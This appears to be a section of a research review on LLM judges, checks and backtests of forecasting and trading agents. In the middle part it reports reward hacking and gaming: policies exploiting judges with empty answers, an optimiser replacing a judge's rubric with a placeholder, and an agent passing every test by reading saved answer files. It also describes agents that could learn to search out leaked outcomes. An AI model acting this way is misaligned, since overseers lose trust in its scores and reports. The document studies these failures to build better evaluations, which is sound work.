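Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, asked whether developers use this defence and what happens when they do. She examined the default judge configurations in eight widely used evaluation frameworks, including DeepEval and LangChain. Committing to an answer first makes sense for 24 of these configurations, but none of the 24 required it. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the candidate in view. These nine share a typing error, which shows that they descend from one prompt. Another 13 gave the judge a reference answer, so committing to an answer matters less for them.

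Gozel then ran best-of-N selection on four small Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, 96 in total, and the two highest-scoring programs from each round became the starting point for the next. Half of each score came from tests visible to the search and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, in one of the standard configurations. A hidden set of tests checked whether the programs were correct. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each of two runs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

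| Task | Standard judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the interval task, the programs were supposed to join ranges that overlap or touch. The incorrect programs also joined ranges with a gap between them, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The standard judge correctly described the line that caused this, but cited it as a reason for full marks. In the commit-first runs, the judge's own solution was correct, and the judge no longer made this mistake.

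In the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed text that it should have rejected. Under the standard judge, the search had recovered by the final round and produced only correct programs. Under the commit-first judge, one run ended with an average of 0.958 on the hidden tests. The other stayed at 0.667, the same score as the judge's own solution, while the evaluator gave it 0.99. Under this judge, a program that handled bad input correctly differed from the solution it had to match.

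Gozel suggests predicting this cheaply by having the judge solve a sample of tasks and marking its solutions with hidden tests. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one of three attempts and never solved the duration task. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, and as a standard judge it let through only 4 wrong programs out of 96. A judge's size or price is therefore a poor guide to its reliability on a particular task. But the probe predicted the main success less clearly. With one correct attempt in three, Opus 4.8 could easily have committed to a wrong interval solution, so the two perfect runs may be partly due to luck.

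The study is small, with four tasks, two runs for the main comparisons and one family of judges. On two of the tasks, the programs were correct from the start and there was nothing to exploit. Gozel has a commercial interest in showing that standard judges fail, because she is founding a company, Evaluator Integrity, that assesses automated evaluators. She has published the tasks, hidden tests and records, so others can check the counts.

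### Why this doesn't carry over to essays and advice

Having the judge commit to its own answer first works when a program can check whether two answers match. But two good essays on the same subject may share no sentences and reach opposite conclusions. If the judge writes its own essay, the differences between it and the candidate don't show which is better, so the judge has to assess quality again, including how convincing the text looks. Gozel left three configurations out of her count for this reason.

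A judge may still be able to check parts of an answer. It could commit to the safe dose of a painkiller before reading medical advice, but not to the best way of reassuring a particular patient. For open-ended work, Zhou proposes committing to a rubric in advance, but leaves this to future research. The candidate could then no longer influence the criteria, but the rubric could still be incomplete, as in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues.

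### Programs that can overrule the judge

Another approach is to use a program to decide whatever it can check, since good prose can't sway it. In the system Wahi describes, one language model rewrites the instructions of another, mostly for reviewing contracts, and a third approves or rejects each change. Before the third model sees a change, a program checks that it isn't too large, doesn't tell the system to read files or run commands, and leaves the required output format intact. The third model can't overrule the program's rejection.

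In an early failure, an optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software could no longer read the judge's output and silently recorded a rating of 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken version as its best.

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of optimisation. In six of these cases, the change lowered the pass rate when the system was retested, once from 89% to 33%. The count includes the placeholder incident, although Wahi writes elsewhere that a person caught that one. Wahi ran no comparison without the checks, so the 13 cases don't show how much worse the final systems would have been.

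Programmatic checks can't correct a judge's assessment of quality. One of Wahi's judges gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1 because it kept claiming memory without releasing it. Another judge failed a correct contract review for not mentioning a stray semicolon. Wahi lists no mechanical remedy for judges that misjudge how serious a flaw is or reject sound reasoning worded differently from the reference.

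A check also covers only what its writer anticipated. Gozel's evaluator ran visible tests alongside the judge, and every wrong interval program passed all of them because no test contained two ranges with a gap of one. *AgentTune* (2026), a library for training agents, caps the judge's score at 0.2 if an answer shares no vocabulary with the documents the agent retrieved. The cap catches an answer invented from nothing, but a policy could avoid it by repeating a few words from the documents.

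Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested what happens after a developer blocks one exploit by rule. They studied 14 types of empty or irrelevant answer that some judges accept. For each type they calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded answers to expect per training step:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers of this type × judge's false-positive rate for the type

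With 256 answers per step, a type of answer that makes up 2% of the total and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3. The type with the highest exposure came first in all 12 main runs where a policy exploited a judge, while the type with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six. The researchers then repeated four runs with one type blocked, and the policy found another each time. In three of the four, it was the type that exposure had predicted.

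Lyu and colleagues had put examples of all 14 types into about a quarter of the policies' earlier fine-tuning data. Without those examples, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. The results are therefore better evidence of which weakness policies exploit first than of how often exploitation happens.

One judge, xVerify, is a small model trained only to compare an answer with a reference. It accepted each of the 14 types on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy learned to exploit it with them. For tasks with a known answer, a narrow judge like this looks much safer than a general one.

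### Checks that the training never sees

Even with these defences, a developer still needs a held-out check to tell whether the policy has improved. The self-internalisation gap from the previous section can't replace that check.

The held-out set has to be large enough to show a difference. For a contract task with 100 cases, Wahi held out 19 and gave the optimisation program only their overall pass rate. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 on the held-out cases, which suggests a real improvement. Most of his other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case could change the result by 12 to 25 points.

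A test set can also include a case that a system can pass only by cheating. One of Wahi's test sets had such a case by accident, because its author had marked a harmless full stop as a serious contract violation. When an agent passed all 47 cases, including that one, Wahi discovered that it had been reading saved answers. Without access to files, it passed 68%. He now plants such cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

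For open-ended work, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trains policies with smaller judges and uses gpt-oss-120b only to evaluate the results. A separate grader isn't necessarily reliable, because gpt-oss-120b also scored the invented refusals highly in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

Access to the truth is more useful the earlier a developer has it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) presents a test environment for reward hacking. In it, removing every hacked example from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning kept hacking near zero throughout the reinforcement learning. This required a reliable check only once, on a fixed set of examples, while the study's other remedies needed some access to the true reward during training.

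### Changing the judge during training

The remaining option is to update the judge during training instead of keeping it fixed. Gupta and Joshi report that learned and self-generated checkers lose accuracy as the policy changes. WebRL, a training method for agents that use websites, retrains its reward model on the policy's latest attempts. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, still calls robustness under long optimisation an open challenge.

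Replacing the judge with another off-the-shelf model is easier but probably less effective. Of 255 wrong answers that all three of Zhou's judges began to accept after training, 117 had fooled none of them before. A replacement judge would therefore already accept wrong answers from the policy. Training a Qwen policy against a Llama judge from the start left a gap of 40 points. Changing only the judge's instructions is even less effective. *AgentTune* picks a different wording at random for each call but reports no test of this, and the constant answers described in an earlier section worked even when the wording changed.

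Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that when the judge is retrained, it and the policy may settle into a form of hacking that neither exposes. They cite evidence that the rewards a model generates for itself often fail to produce a reliable judge without human preference data. The judge needs new information from outside the training loop. Human labels can provide it, but developers turned to LLM judges to avoid the cost of those labels.

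Developers can also restrain the policy instead of changing the judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a policy on grade-school maths against a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had the correct answers. Without restraint, the policy learned to add unnecessary brackets and formatting tags, and the judge's score rose sharply after accuracy had peaked. A penalty for moving away from the original policy prevented the worst of this. A penalty on steep gradients, which discourages the policy from settling where small changes sharply alter the reward, gave better final accuracy. The first penalty worked less well in the earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, so how well restraint works seems to depend on the judge and the task.

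## How does the future leak into a backtest of a language model?

A backtest scores answers against what happened, so good writing can't raise the score. The weakness is that the outcome is already on record when the test takes place, and it may have reached the system through its training data, its search results or even the wording of the questions.

### Outcomes in the training data

FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* points out that nobody backtests human traders, because a person can't forget how the Brexit vote went and then say what they would have done before it. Language models have the same problem. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3 on 2,000 stock market facts from between January 2022 and June 2023. The models averaged 85% on questions about a share's price on a given day, where full marks required an answer within 1%,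 and 90% on questions about price trends over several weeks.

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) describes leakage as knowledge of the period after a given date, which need not include the particular outcome. A model that knows 2022 was a bad year for technology shares has an advantage in a backtest of that year even if it remembers no prices.

Even a faint memory can improve a score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as something that pulls the forecast part of the way towards the true outcome. If *b* is the Brier score of the honest forecast and *w* is the share of the distance covered, then

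improvement in Brier score = b × w(2 − w)

In the election example from the first section, a forecast of 40% for the eventual winner, made without leaked information, gets a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory of the result moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score drops to 0.09, so even this partial leak removes three quarters of the error.

To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks in training data. They trained two copies of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on text that differed only in its invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The first copy read reports that gave the outcomes, and the second read the same reports with the outcomes removed. One report per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the second, and 64 reports per question improved it by 0.063. The two copies scored about the same on questions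 for which neither had read a report.

With 64 reports, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. Leakage therefore helps most on questions where a forecast without it would have been poor, and a developer is likely to find success on those questions most impressive. The formula overestimated the effect on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read.

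### Cutoff dates

Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date when a model's knowledge is supposed to end, and testers assume the model knows nothing about later events. Paleka and colleagues warn that companies publish these dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, and don't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The date may cover only the main training text, and the conversations and human ratings used to refine the model may be more recent.

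One example is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that it had no information about a meeting. When its instructions gave November 2023 as the cutoff, it correctly answered 15 November. This suggests that its training data extended past the stated cutoff, but doesn't prove it, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October and the model could have guessed the date.

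A developer's standing instructions to a model can also contain facts from after the model's training cutoff. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff. This doesn't affect testers who use the model without those instructions.

A model's knowledge can also effectively end months before its published cutoff, according to work by Jia cited in *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't make a test on questions from after the cutoff any less safe, but it makes scores before and after the cutoff harder to compare, because the model knows little about some of the earlier events it is assumed to know.

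### Search results

Forecasters are of little use if they can't look anything up, so most systems include a search tool, which the tester restricts to pages from before the reference date. Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo all offer such a filter. Paleka and colleagues found that it often fails, because websites update pages without changing the publication date and old pages have sidebars and comments with current news. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and allowed only pages from January to September. The results included a page dated 14 January that mentioned the prize.

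Limiting a search to old pages can still leak the future, because today's search engine chooses and ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time. The top five results of a search for "Yamal" limited to the first half of 2022 included a fan forum's discussion of a 14-year-old footballer who later became famous. Such results could tell a forecaster which people and places were about to matter. Paleka and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so the examples show that the problem exists but not how often it changes a forecast.

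Some developers have a second program discard any page that clearly mentions later events. This filter misses some pages, and discarding the others introduces a subtler bias. Suppose a newspaper predicted that a candidate would lose, then updated the article after she won. A forecaster working at the time could have read the original and been misled. The filter removes the updated article from the backtest, so the forecaster being tested avoids a mistake it might have made.

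Financial data have the same problem. In 2002, Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases now hold only the corrected figures. A strategy tested on those figures would avoid Enron's shares because of information that no investor had in 2000.

### Questions that give away the answer

A tester usually picks questions whose answers are already known, and that choice can reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If the question appears in a 2025 backtest, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a well-known forecasting dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. In another dataset, by Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%. Testers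 can prevent this leak by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test.

Leakage is worse when questions are written after the fact. Several research groups have had a language model read news articles and write questions as if the events hadn't happened yet. But newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't. One dataset built this way includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that in October, and anyone who knows the question came from a news article will answer yes.

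To measure how much a question's wording reveals about its answer, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any documents. It got up to 80% on four-choice questions from that dataset, where guessing gets 25%. The small model still got 55% on new questions generated with a more recent model and better instructions. On yes-or-no questions written by people, where guessing gets 50%, it got 55% on those from the forecasting site Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold. Part of that smaller advantage may be legitimate, since a forecaster can fairly learn that dramatic events seldom happen.

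A backtest built from the news also leaves out many questions with surprising answers. If a company shuts down early in 2025, newspapers stop writing about it, and nobody later generates a question about its third-quarter revenue. In 2024 that would have been a reasonable question, and the answer, zero, would have been a surprise.

### Trading agents before and after the cutoff

If memory explains a system's success, its results should get worse when it trades in a period after its training. Li and colleagues tested this with five published trading agents: FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCON and TradingAgents. All five ran on GPT-4o and traded NASDAQ-100 stocks in two periods. The first, April to September 2021, was well before the model's cutoff of October 2023, and the second, July to December 2024, was after it.

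Every agent did much worse in the second period, with total returns falling by between 50% (TradingAgents) and 72% (FinMem). The Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a safe investment by the volatility of returns, fell by between 51% (QuantAgent) and 62% (FinCON). Li and colleagues describe the profits as collapsing to a statistical zero, but these figures don't show that, because an agent whose return fell by half, from 40% to 20%, would still have beaten the market.

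It's also doubtful whether the two periods are comparable. Li and colleagues chose them because the market rose by similar amounts, 13.79% in the first and 13.35% in the second by their figures. But two half-years with the same gain can differ in volatility, in how many stocks rose and in whether trends lasted, all of which affect how much an active trader can earn. US short-term interest rates were also close to zero in 2021 and above 4% in late 2024. The Sharpe ratio subtracts the return on a safe investment, so at actual rates the same trading profit would give a lower ratio in the second period. With only one period on each side, luck could explain part of the difference, since even the random seed can shift a trading agent's returns by several percentage points.

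Zhang and Stadie have a more basic objection to comparing scores before and after a cutoff. They tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half, probably because a model has good background knowledge about events soon after its cutoff and increasingly stale knowledge about later ones. An auditor would normally take this difference as a sign of leakage, but Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate leakage from this legitimate advantage, however many questions a tester collects. A model that traded in late 2024 with knowledge that ended in October 2023 was also handicapped by stale knowledge.

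Li and colleagues have other evidence that points to memory. They altered what the agents saw for ten large companies on 30 dates each, for instance by removing an earnings report or replacing the price history with random movements. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. An agent might ignore altered inputs for other reasons, such as a habit of recommending well-known stocks, but an agent that hardly responds to its inputs is not analysing them. Together with the memory test, this suggests that leakage probably caused part of the fall, though the study doesn't show how much.

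A better design compares models with different training cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden drop in a model's performance at its own cutoff that doesn't appear in other models at the same date, since background knowledge should fade gradually while memorised answers stop abruptly. On programming problems with known publication dates, GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9 percentage points at its own cutoff, relative to models with later cutoffs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points. Neither had a significant drop at any other date tested.

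On forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie found this sign of leakage in one model, GPT-5.5. Its advantage over forecasts that related models had made in real time fell by 0.078 in Brier score at its December 2025 cutoff. Only 60 of the 399 questions were from before that date, so the estimate is rough. Five other models seemed to leak in the simple before-and-after comparison, but no significant leakage remained after Zhang and Stadie adjusted for a similar model's results. Their test could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1, which would still matter in a close ranking.

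### Agents that search for leaks

In most of these cases, the system did nothing to obtain the leak. The outcome was in its training data, or its search tool returned a page that revealed it. But training an agent on its backtest score rewards it for every leak it finds.

Training could greatly increase leakage by teaching an agent to search more. Suppose a date filter lets the outcome through in 5% of searches. An agent that searches once per question sees the answer to 5% of the questions. If it learns to search 20 times per question, and the filter fails independently each time, it sees the answer to 64%. It could see even more by learning which kinds of search tend to return updated pages. A leakage rate measured before training would then be far too low, just as a judge's false-positive rate before training is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

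The evidence that forecasting systems exploit leaks in backtests is still indirect. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that systems exploited the flaws they describe, only that they could have done so, perhaps without anyone intending it. Their closest example is the small model that learned to answer from the wording of the questions. It shows that models learn such shortcuts quickly in ordinary training, but it had no tools and so could not search for leaked information.

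Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on share data from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022, which the training data included. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On unseen data, accuracy fell by about a fifth. The result shows that a backtest rewards memorising, and that memorising can damage real skill. It doesn't show an agent seeking out answers, because the researchers had put them in the training data. The closest case of that is the one Wahi reported, where an agent passed every test by reading saved files, but its task was reviewing contracts.

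Training on past events causes leakage even if the model never searches. If a model is trained on the question "Who will win the election?" and later on "Who will win the primaries?", the first answer reveals much about the second. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues note that the model has then always seen what happened just before each event. It is therefore trained only to forecast a short time ahead.

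### Older models and hidden names

The most thorough way to rule out memory of a period is to use a model trained only on earlier text. Some researchers train a series of models, each on text up to a given year. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) also mentions Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter "vintage" model trained on text up to 1930. FutureSearch describes a proposal by the researcher Owain Evans to train a model on text up to 2019 and test whether it could anticipate events such as the Covid-19 pandemic.

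Researchers can use these models to study scientific questions about forecasting, but a developer usually wants to know how good a particular current model is. Zhang and Stadie point out that a leak-free substitute would need a training cutoff before every test question, which would make it too outdated to stand in for the current model. The backtest would therefore measure the substitute's performance, not the current model's.

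A cheaper approach is to keep the current model and hide names and dates so that it can't match the case to its training data. Zhang and Stadie cite work by Glasserman and Lin, who used this method to separate memory from analysis in predictions of share returns. But a model could still recognise an unnamed electric-car maker whose chief executive has just bought a social network. Removing such details would make recognition harder, but would also remove information that a forecaster who didn't know the outcome would use. Zhang and Stadie also cite a study by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, which found that telling the model to ignore what it learned from later data doesn't work.

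### Archived search results

A tester can prevent leaks through search by saving web pages before the outcome is known. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, sends agents to research each question while it is still open and saves everything they read, typically 10,000 to 20,000 pages per question. Later agents search only these saved pages. The company's first set had about 150 questions and 1.5 million pages, and its second has 1,500 questions. The saved pages cannot change, but later agents can find only what the earlier agents read, so the test may undervalue an agent that researches differently. Saving pages also doesn't prevent leaks from the model's own memory, and FutureSearch relies on training cutoffs to exclude those.

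Ye and colleagues instead built an archive of about 18 million public Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. They used it to replay questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, the database itself blocked any posts not written before a chosen date, so the agent could not get around the limit. The forecasters were nine open-weight models that predate the test period.

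Access to the archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. The largest relative improvement was for Qwen3 32B, from 0.234 to 0.179. The archive helped most with sports, awards and commodity prices, where people on Reddit discuss checkable facts. It made forecasts worse in entertainment, mainly on questions about whether a song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't, and the models usually predicted that until the archive showed them posts by excited fans and they changed their answers.

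The archive may be free of later posts, but Ye and colleagues' choice of questions still depended on the answers. They wanted questions that Reddit had discussed, so they had a language model look for posts supporting the side that turned out to be right, and kept only questions with strong support. That removed many cases in which Reddit was silent or wrong. A forecaster who uses Reddit today can't make this selection, so searching probably helps less in practice. The final set of 216 questions is also about half yes and half no, while 83% of the resolved questions in the original pool ended in no.

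### Questions from after the cutoff

Testing a model only on events after its training cutoff prevents it from recalling the outcomes from memory, provided the tester leaves a margin for inaccurate dates. Paleka and colleagues suggest a few months. The safest starting point for test events is the model's release date, since most developers don't change a model's weights after that.

A backtest can therefore use only events that happened between the model's training cutoff and the present. This period is short and shrinking, because developers now release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them sooner. That leaves fewer questions to test on, which makes scores noisier, and all of them concern events a few months ahead at most. FutureSearch estimates that testing on events more than a year old would mean going back to an earlier generation of models. If developers begin to update models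 continuously, no usable period will remain. A system that searches the web also needs an archive from before the events, because the current web contains the answers. A live test on events that have not yet happened avoids both problems but takes longer, as a later section discusses.

### Automatic checks

A program can also check a finished backtest for information from the future. Cao and colleagues did this for backtests that AI agents build. A language model plays an investor who asks for a test of a trading strategy and gives the details only when asked. The agent has to find its own data on the web and use nothing from after a cutoff date. Programs then check that every row of data is dated before the cutoff, that every trade takes place on a later day than the signal that prompted it, and that each trade uses only figures that companies had already published.

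Four coding agents, including Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, completed 120 sessions. The data passed the date check in 55 sessions, and the trades passed the look-ahead check in 63. Not all of the failures were leaks, because an agent also failed if it delivered nothing to check. The agents also ran into a five-minute limit on 70% of their turns. Leakage is clearer in the 35 sessions that satisfied the simulated investor. In 15 of them, the agent had used data from after the cutoff date or made trades too early.

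None of the sessions passed every check, and neither did any of 30 more by a model without tools, mainly because no agent delivered a record of trades that reproduced its reported profits. Cao and colleagues would have accepted 17 of those 35 sessions if they had relied only on the checks that an LLM judge performs.

Cao and colleagues then gave one agent a memory and let it retry each task with feedback from the checks. It eventually passed all ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 attempts. This suggests that agents can learn to respect dates when they are penalised for ignoring them. But because the checks are fixed, the agent may have learned partly how to satisfy them. The financial experts who validated the grading examined only sessions from the main experiment, not these retries. A date check can also miss revised data. Enron's earnings for 2000 were later corrected, and the corrected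 figure could pass as one from 2000.

A developer might instead ask a language model to check the backtest for mistakes. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* with 48 pairs of backtests. Each pair was identical except for a flaw planted in one of the two, such as a signal calculated from the next day's price. The table shows the results when the language model read the code.

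| Auditor | Instructions | Flawed backtests caught (of 48) | Sound backtests flagged (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Find any flaws | 35 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | With a list of possible flaws | 48 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | List, and a warning that sound backtests are common | 48 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | List and warning | 42 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | List and warning | 48 | 8 |
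| GPT-4o mini | List and warning | 48 | 38 |

With the simplest instructions, the first auditor flagged more sound backtests than flawed ones. In most of the false alarms, it cited a line of code meant to prevent the mistake it was reporting. It also caught only one of six cases in which the code prepared its data using figures from the whole period, including later years.

Adding one sentence eliminated the false alarms for DeepSeek but not for GPT-4o mini, so a developer has to test each auditor on sound backtests as well as flawed ones. The sample is small and artificial, with six examples of each flaw, and Ulesov and colleagues have no human results for comparison. This kind of auditor is also an LLM judge, so the problems described in the earlier sections return if a developer rewards an agent for getting past it.

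### Clean scores that don't carry over

Paleka and colleagues argue, for several reasons, that a good backtest score may be weak evidence of how well a model forecasts in practice, even if the tester closes every channel through which the future leaks.

A language model may match human forecasters in a backtest by repeating forecasts it has read. Many test questions come from prediction sites, where the crowd's forecast is public. For example, people have been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and a model that has read those odds can repeat them. Human forecasters can see the odds too, but they have a reason to try to beat them. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose giving the model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it.

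The questions may also be unrepresentative. In ForecastBench, a widely used benchmark, about half of the 6,402 questions in its developers' breakdown come from a single database of armed conflicts and follow one of two templates. Polymarket has many questions about sport and cryptocurrency. A model that does well on these topics may not do well on others, such as drug approvals.

Averages can hide differences in skill. A test might have 50 toss-up questions and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but can only say 50% on the toss-ups gets an average Brier score of 0.125. One who knows only the frequency of the rare events, but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the toss-ups, averages about 0.10 and ranks higher, because lower scores are better. A user who needs warning of rare disasters would choose the wrong system if they went by the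 average.

Finally, a ranking can reward gambling. Many questions about 2025 depended on who won the American election in 2024. An honest forecaster in September 2024 would have averaged over both possibilities, while one who assumed a particular winner would have done very well or very badly. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with repeated flips of a biased coin, which is equally likely to land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. An honest forecaster says 50% for every flip and expects a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who bets on heads by always saying two thirds expects 0.22 if the coin favours heads and 0.33 if it favours tails. The honest forecaster does better on average, but if one rival bets on heads and another on tails, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster over a long series.

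It is unclear whether current models gamble in this way, and Paleka and colleagues note that the models' forecasts aren't very consistent. Even if they don't, when a developer compares many models with different biases, the one whose bias happens to match events will score highest. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own reference date, so that a single event such as the 2024 election can decide the results in only one of them.

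## How can a backtest mislead when nothing leaks?

Even when nothing leaks, a strategy can do well in a backtest by luck. History happened only once, so five years of prices are a small sample. A developer who tries enough strategies on them will find some that fit by chance. Finance researchers have worked out how large this effect is and how much evidence a strategy needs to overcome it.

### The best of many worthless strategies

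Researchers usually measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return in excess of a safe investment's, divided by the standard deviation of that excess. To annualize the ratio, they multiply it by the square root of the number of returns in a year. For example, a strategy that beats the safe investment by an average of 0.05% a day, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a daily ratio of 0.05. With 252 trading days in a year, its annual ratio is 0.05 × √252, or about 0.8.

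The annual Sharpe ratio measured in a backtest is only an estimate of the strategy's true ratio. For a strategy with no skill, whose true ratio is zero, the standard error is about 1/√y after y years. Such a strategy therefore has roughly a one-in-six chance of showing a ratio above 1 after one year. After five years the standard error is still 0.45. Only more years of data reduce it, so measuring returns daily instead of weekly doesn't help.

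Bailey and colleagues calculated what happens when a researcher tries N strategies and keeps the best. If all of them are worthless and independent of each other, and their returns follow a normal distribution, the best one lies on average about this many standard errors above zero:

expected maximum ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N*e*))

Here γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and *e* is about 2.718. Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 100 strategies, the two values of Z⁻¹ are 2.33 and 2.68, so the expected maximum is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53 standard errors. Over five years, that is an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.53/√5, or 1.13, with no skill at all. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies had a ratio of 0.98 from 2017 to 2021, according to Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*

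The formula also gives the minimum backtest length, the number of years of data needed to keep the best worthless strategy's expected ratio from exceeding 1.

| Strategies tried | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Annual Sharpe ratio over five years | Years needed to keep it at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
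| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 14.9 |

The first few tries inflate the ratio most. Ten tries produce a ratio of 0.70, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.27. The table overstates the problem when the strategies are similar, because a hundred moving-average rules that differ by a day or two are far from a hundred independent tries.

### Raising the bar with each trial

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, turns this into a test. The researcher starts by counting every strategy tried, N, and calculating V, the variance of their Sharpe ratios. These give a threshold:

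SR₀ = √V × expected maximum for N trials

The threshold is roughly the ratio that the best strategy would reach by luck. The researcher then asks how far the winner's ratio, SR, lies above it:

DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4) ]

T is the number of returns, and in this formula the Sharpe ratios are per period (per day, for example) instead of annual. Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. The denominator corrects for the returns' skewness, γ₃, and kurtosis, γ₄, which measures how common extreme values are. A strategy that earns a little on most days and occasionally loses a lot gets a lower DSR than one with the same Sharpe ratio and symmetrical returns. By convention, a strategy passes if its DSR is at least 0.95.

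In one of Gencay's experiments, a search of 102 trials on five years of data produced a winner with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69, against a threshold of 1.21. The difference is about 1.07 standard errors (0.48 × √5), which gives a DSR of 0.86, so the strategy fails. If it had been the only strategy tried, the threshold would have been zero, the same result would have been 3.8 standard errors above it, and the DSR would have been above 0.999. A researcher who commits to one idea before looking at the data therefore needs much less evidence than one who searches.

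The test is reliable only if the developer counts the trials correctly. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 published studies, gives the example of a developer who tries four prompts with three memory settings and runs each of the 12 combinations five times. There are 12 candidates if the developer chooses the combination with the best average, but 60 if the developer reports the best single run. Similar prompts produce similar trades, so the developer has to estimate the number of independent trials rather than use either figure.

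### Does the winner stay ahead?

A second test is whether picking the best strategy on one part of the record helps on the rest. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines the probability of overfitting as the chance that the best strategy on one half of the record falls below the median strategy on the other half.

To estimate the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), a researcher makes a table of profits and losses with one row per day and one column per strategy tried. The researcher then cuts the rows into equal blocks, usually 16. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 ways to use eight for choosing a strategy and the other eight for checking it. For each split, a program finds the strategy that did best on the choosing half and looks up its rank on the checking half. The estimated PBO is the share of splits in which that rank is below the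 median.

With four blocks, say one for each year from 2021 to 2024, there are only six splits. Suppose a researcher has tried 100 strategies, and the winner of 2021 and 2022 comes 70th in 2023 and 2024. That split counts as overfitting. If four of the six splits do, the PBO is 67%. Strategies with no skill would average about 50%, because the winner's rank on the other half would be random. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting anything with a PBO above 5%.

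In one of the paper's examples, the winners had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 on the half of the data used to choose them, but 78% of them lost money on the other half. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was 74%. With a real investment strategy, only about 3% of the winners lost money on the other half.

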